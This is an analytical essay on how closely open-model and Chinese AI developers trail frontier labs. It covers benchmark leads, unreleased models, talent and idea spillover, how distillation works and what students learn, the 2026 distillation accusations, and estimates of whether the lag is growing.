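The leading companies are usually much closer to one another than to the best open models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but the next longest lead, by OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, lasted only a little over three months. Since GPT-4 lost the lead in February 2024, it has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

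These figures exaggerate how often companies overtake each other, because they count models rather than companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led in March 2026, and its GPT-5.5 Pro took over in April. Many of the changes are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.5 Pro was less than three points ahead of Google's best model, and the margin of error on either score spans more than ten points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost the lead to an OpenAI reasoning model in September 2024. Anthropic did not regain it until June 2026, when, as ProPakistani reported, Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by a single point. If leads compounded strongly, a company that had been behind for 21 months should have found it very hard to regain the lead.

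For reasoning models, the length of a lead has depended heavily on the test. DeepSeek released its open model R1 four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, and R1 was about as good as o1 on many benchmarks. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found in 2025 that no open model had matched o1 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, even after 11 months.

Claude Mythos Preview made the largest recent jump in a single field, hacking. It scored about seven months ahead of the trend in Epoch AI's hacking index (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*), but the gap to its nearest rival was small. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

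In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the general index, and eight days later Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Equally capable models can still differ in cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI chose which comparisons to publish, so this one probably favors Astra. But a developer that really could run an equally good model at a twentieth of the cost could put many more copies to work on its own research, even though the index would show no gap between the models.

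### Microsoft's base model

One recent comparison uses losses instead of benchmarks. After Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, announced that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on the same text. thezvi quotes him as saying the model is roughly comparable to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can rarely compare two developers' losses directly, but they can here because both companies use the same tokenizer.

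On OpenAI's scale, 0.819 is about 60% of the way from GPT-4 to the model behind the mathematical results. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale by mid-July, and Microsoft finished pretraining its model in September, after 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). So Microsoft was at least two months behind at this stage, and probably several more, since OpenAI must have finished its base model some time before it sold the product.

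In October Suleyman had told staff that the model beat OpenAI's with only a quarter of the computing power, according to a Business Insider report cited in IT之家's *在 OpenAI 擅长的领域打败 OpenAI*. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because a follower that uses today's methods to reach a level the leader reached a while ago should expect to need much less compute. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold a year, better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a quarter in about nine months.

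Microsoft also had unusual help from its licence to OpenAI's models and other intellectual property, which runs until 2032. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much Microsoft's researchers learned from this material. The case shows that a rich company with good access can nearly catch up in pretraining, but not that a company without that access could, or that Microsoft can match the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

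### Models that nobody outside can test

All these lags compare models that outsiders can use. If the leader keeps a finished model to itself for $h_L$ months before releasing it, and the follower waits $h_F$ months, then

$$\ell_{\text{public}} = \ell_{\text{true}} + h_F - h_L$$

If the leader waits five months to release a finished model, the follower waits one, and the public lag is four months, the true lag is eight months. A leader that started holding its models back for longer would appear to be losing its lead.

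In November, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 6.9 points higher on the company's own index than Fable 5.2, which it had just released. Its released models had gained 9.5 points in the previous five months, so the gap is worth roughly three to four months of progress. OpenAI's record of losses also includes an internal model that is better than GPT-6.2.

Followers have unreleased models too, but a company known for strong open models has less reason to delay releasing them. Moonshot planned to let anyone download K3 within 11 days of its launch. The true lag between open and closed developers is therefore probably a few months longer than the lag between their public releases. The leaders may delay their releases by similar amounts, which would make the public gaps between them close to the true ones.

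### Copying ideas, hiring people and downloading models

Leads this short are surprising given the difference in resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Spillover, which determined whether the gap grew in the two-developer model, makes up for some of this difference.

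Followers learn from the leader's papers, and they can still work out a lot when the leader publishes little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. One thing they learned from o1 was that such models could be built, so they knew where to spend their effort.

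This kind of copying takes at least a few months, because even a follower that understood a new method on the day it appeared would still have to train a model with it. The leader keeps improving in the meantime. Followers also have to do their own research. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn everything they needed from other developers' work.

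Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. This doesn't always help followers, because the richest companies can hire researchers away from them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China.

Publishing a model's weights gives away more than publishing a paper, since anyone can continue training the model from where its developer stopped. Leaders can also study these models and learn from followers, so Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for much of a tenfold gap in compute. That may understate how much copying helps followers, since they have more to copy if the leader has found more.

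### How distillation works

Distillation is the route that governments worry about most. The follower sends many questions to the stronger model (the teacher), saves the answers and trains its own model (the student) on them. Training works as it does in pretraining, except that the student learns to predict the teacher's answers.

Researchers who have the teacher's weights can train the student better by having it match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. The student then also learns which other tokens were plausible and how likely each was. A rival that only buys access usually gets just the text, and often not all of it, because OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its models since o1, partly to stop competitors from copying it.

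Distillation takes surprisingly little text. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch tentatively estimates that distilling a broad range of abilities takes several times less compute than developing them without distillation, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

Distillation could shorten a follower's lag by months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods is a year behind. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of four, the remaining gap is 2.5-fold, or just under five months. The measured lags are about that long, though many other combinations of causes would produce the same lag.

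### What a student learns

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, and the results depended heavily on the student's size.

| Model | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
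| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On the easier mathematics, even the smallest student kept most of R1's ability, but on the science questions it did little better than guessing, which would score 25%. A small model can apparently learn to set out and check a calculation, but it lacks the capacity to store the knowledge that the science questions need. DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers. It reached only 47% on AIME, far below the version trained to imitate R1.

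A model trained to imitate a stronger one can look more capable than it is. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but on tasks that the training examples hardly covered, the imitations closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They picked up its confident style without its accuracy. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

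More recent results on distillation are more favorable. Yue and colleagues found that it let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, and Gandhi and colleagues found that Llama could learn useful reasoning habits even from solutions with wrong answers. The student models in these experiments started from stronger base models or learned from longer worked solutions, which may explain the difference.

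Some model traits don't transfer between companies. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only when both models had started from the same base model. A rival that trained a different base model on the first model's text would get only what that text demonstrates.

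Distillation reduces a lead more easily than it reverses one. A student can outperform its teacher if the student's developer adds its own reinforcement learning, but that requires the tasks, verifiers and compute that distillation was supposed to save. The leader can also keep its best model private so that followers can't distill it.

### The accusations of 2026

Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July.

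In the Reuters report, an American official called distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's view supports tighter restrictions and the other view gives Chinese researchers more of the credit.

Kimi K3 fits either account. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so badly at exploits, possibly because the American models' safeguards block many requests for exploits and so leave a rival few examples to copy. K3 would then do worse on tasks that Claude and GPT refuse than on tasks they answer freely. But Moonshot may simply have done less of its own training on hacking.

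There is better evidence that distillation isn't necessary. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* describes the models it released in June as built "with zero distillation", and Magic, which has few chips, reported a more efficient pretraining recipe than any leading open model's. Such efficiency has to come from better methods and data, and Magic's figures suggest that Moonshot's has improved too. Distillation probably accounts for a good part of how well Chinese models reason and follow instructions, but for much less of the capability of their base models. If so, cutting off access would lengthen the lag but wouldn't stop followers from improving.

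### Whether the lag is growing

The estimates for open models since 2025 cover a wide range.

| Period | What the estimate covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | General index, Epoch AI | 3.5 |
| January to May 2026 | General index, Epoch AI | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| April 2026 | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 only, CAISI | 8 |
| First half of 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
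| First half of 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| Most of 2025 | Hacking, AISI | 6 to 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Hacking, AISI | 4 to 7 |
| October 2026 | Hacking, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the tests differ more than the dates do. Only comparisons by the same method are good evidence of change, and they disagree. AISI's estimate of the lag shrank. The lag on both public and private benchmarks grew after January 2025, but open models were closer that month, when R1 was released, than they have been since, so almost any later date would show growth. CAISI describes a fairly steady lead of about eight months for American models over Chinese ones.

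SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* offers a reason for the disagreement. It divides the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents. It argues that the gap opens at the start of each period, when a leading company finds something new, and closes as others work out how the company did it. If that's right, the size of the gap depends on when in the cycle someone measures it.

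The data fit a roughly stable lag, but they don't rule out slow compounding. A lag of 3.5 months in mid-2024 that grew by 50% a year would have reached about seven months by March 2026, well within the range of the 2026 estimates. A sudden divergence would be easier to see. If open models had fallen more than a year behind in all areas, every one of these measures should have shown it, and none did.

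The gap could still widen for reasons that have little to do with feedback. American companies are building much larger data centres, while export controls limit China's supply of chips. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, as saying that the gap may already be widening.

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 13 points between June and November 2026, more than twice the usual pace. This is the hardest test of whether followers can keep up, and it began after Epoch AI's last estimate of the general lag, in May. At this faster pace, a steady four-month lag would mean a gap of about ten points. If followers stay four to ten months behind, an open model should match Fable 5.2's score of 174 between March and September 2027. If none has done so by the end of that year, the lag will have passed 13 months, about as long as DeepSeek-V2 took to match GPT-4.
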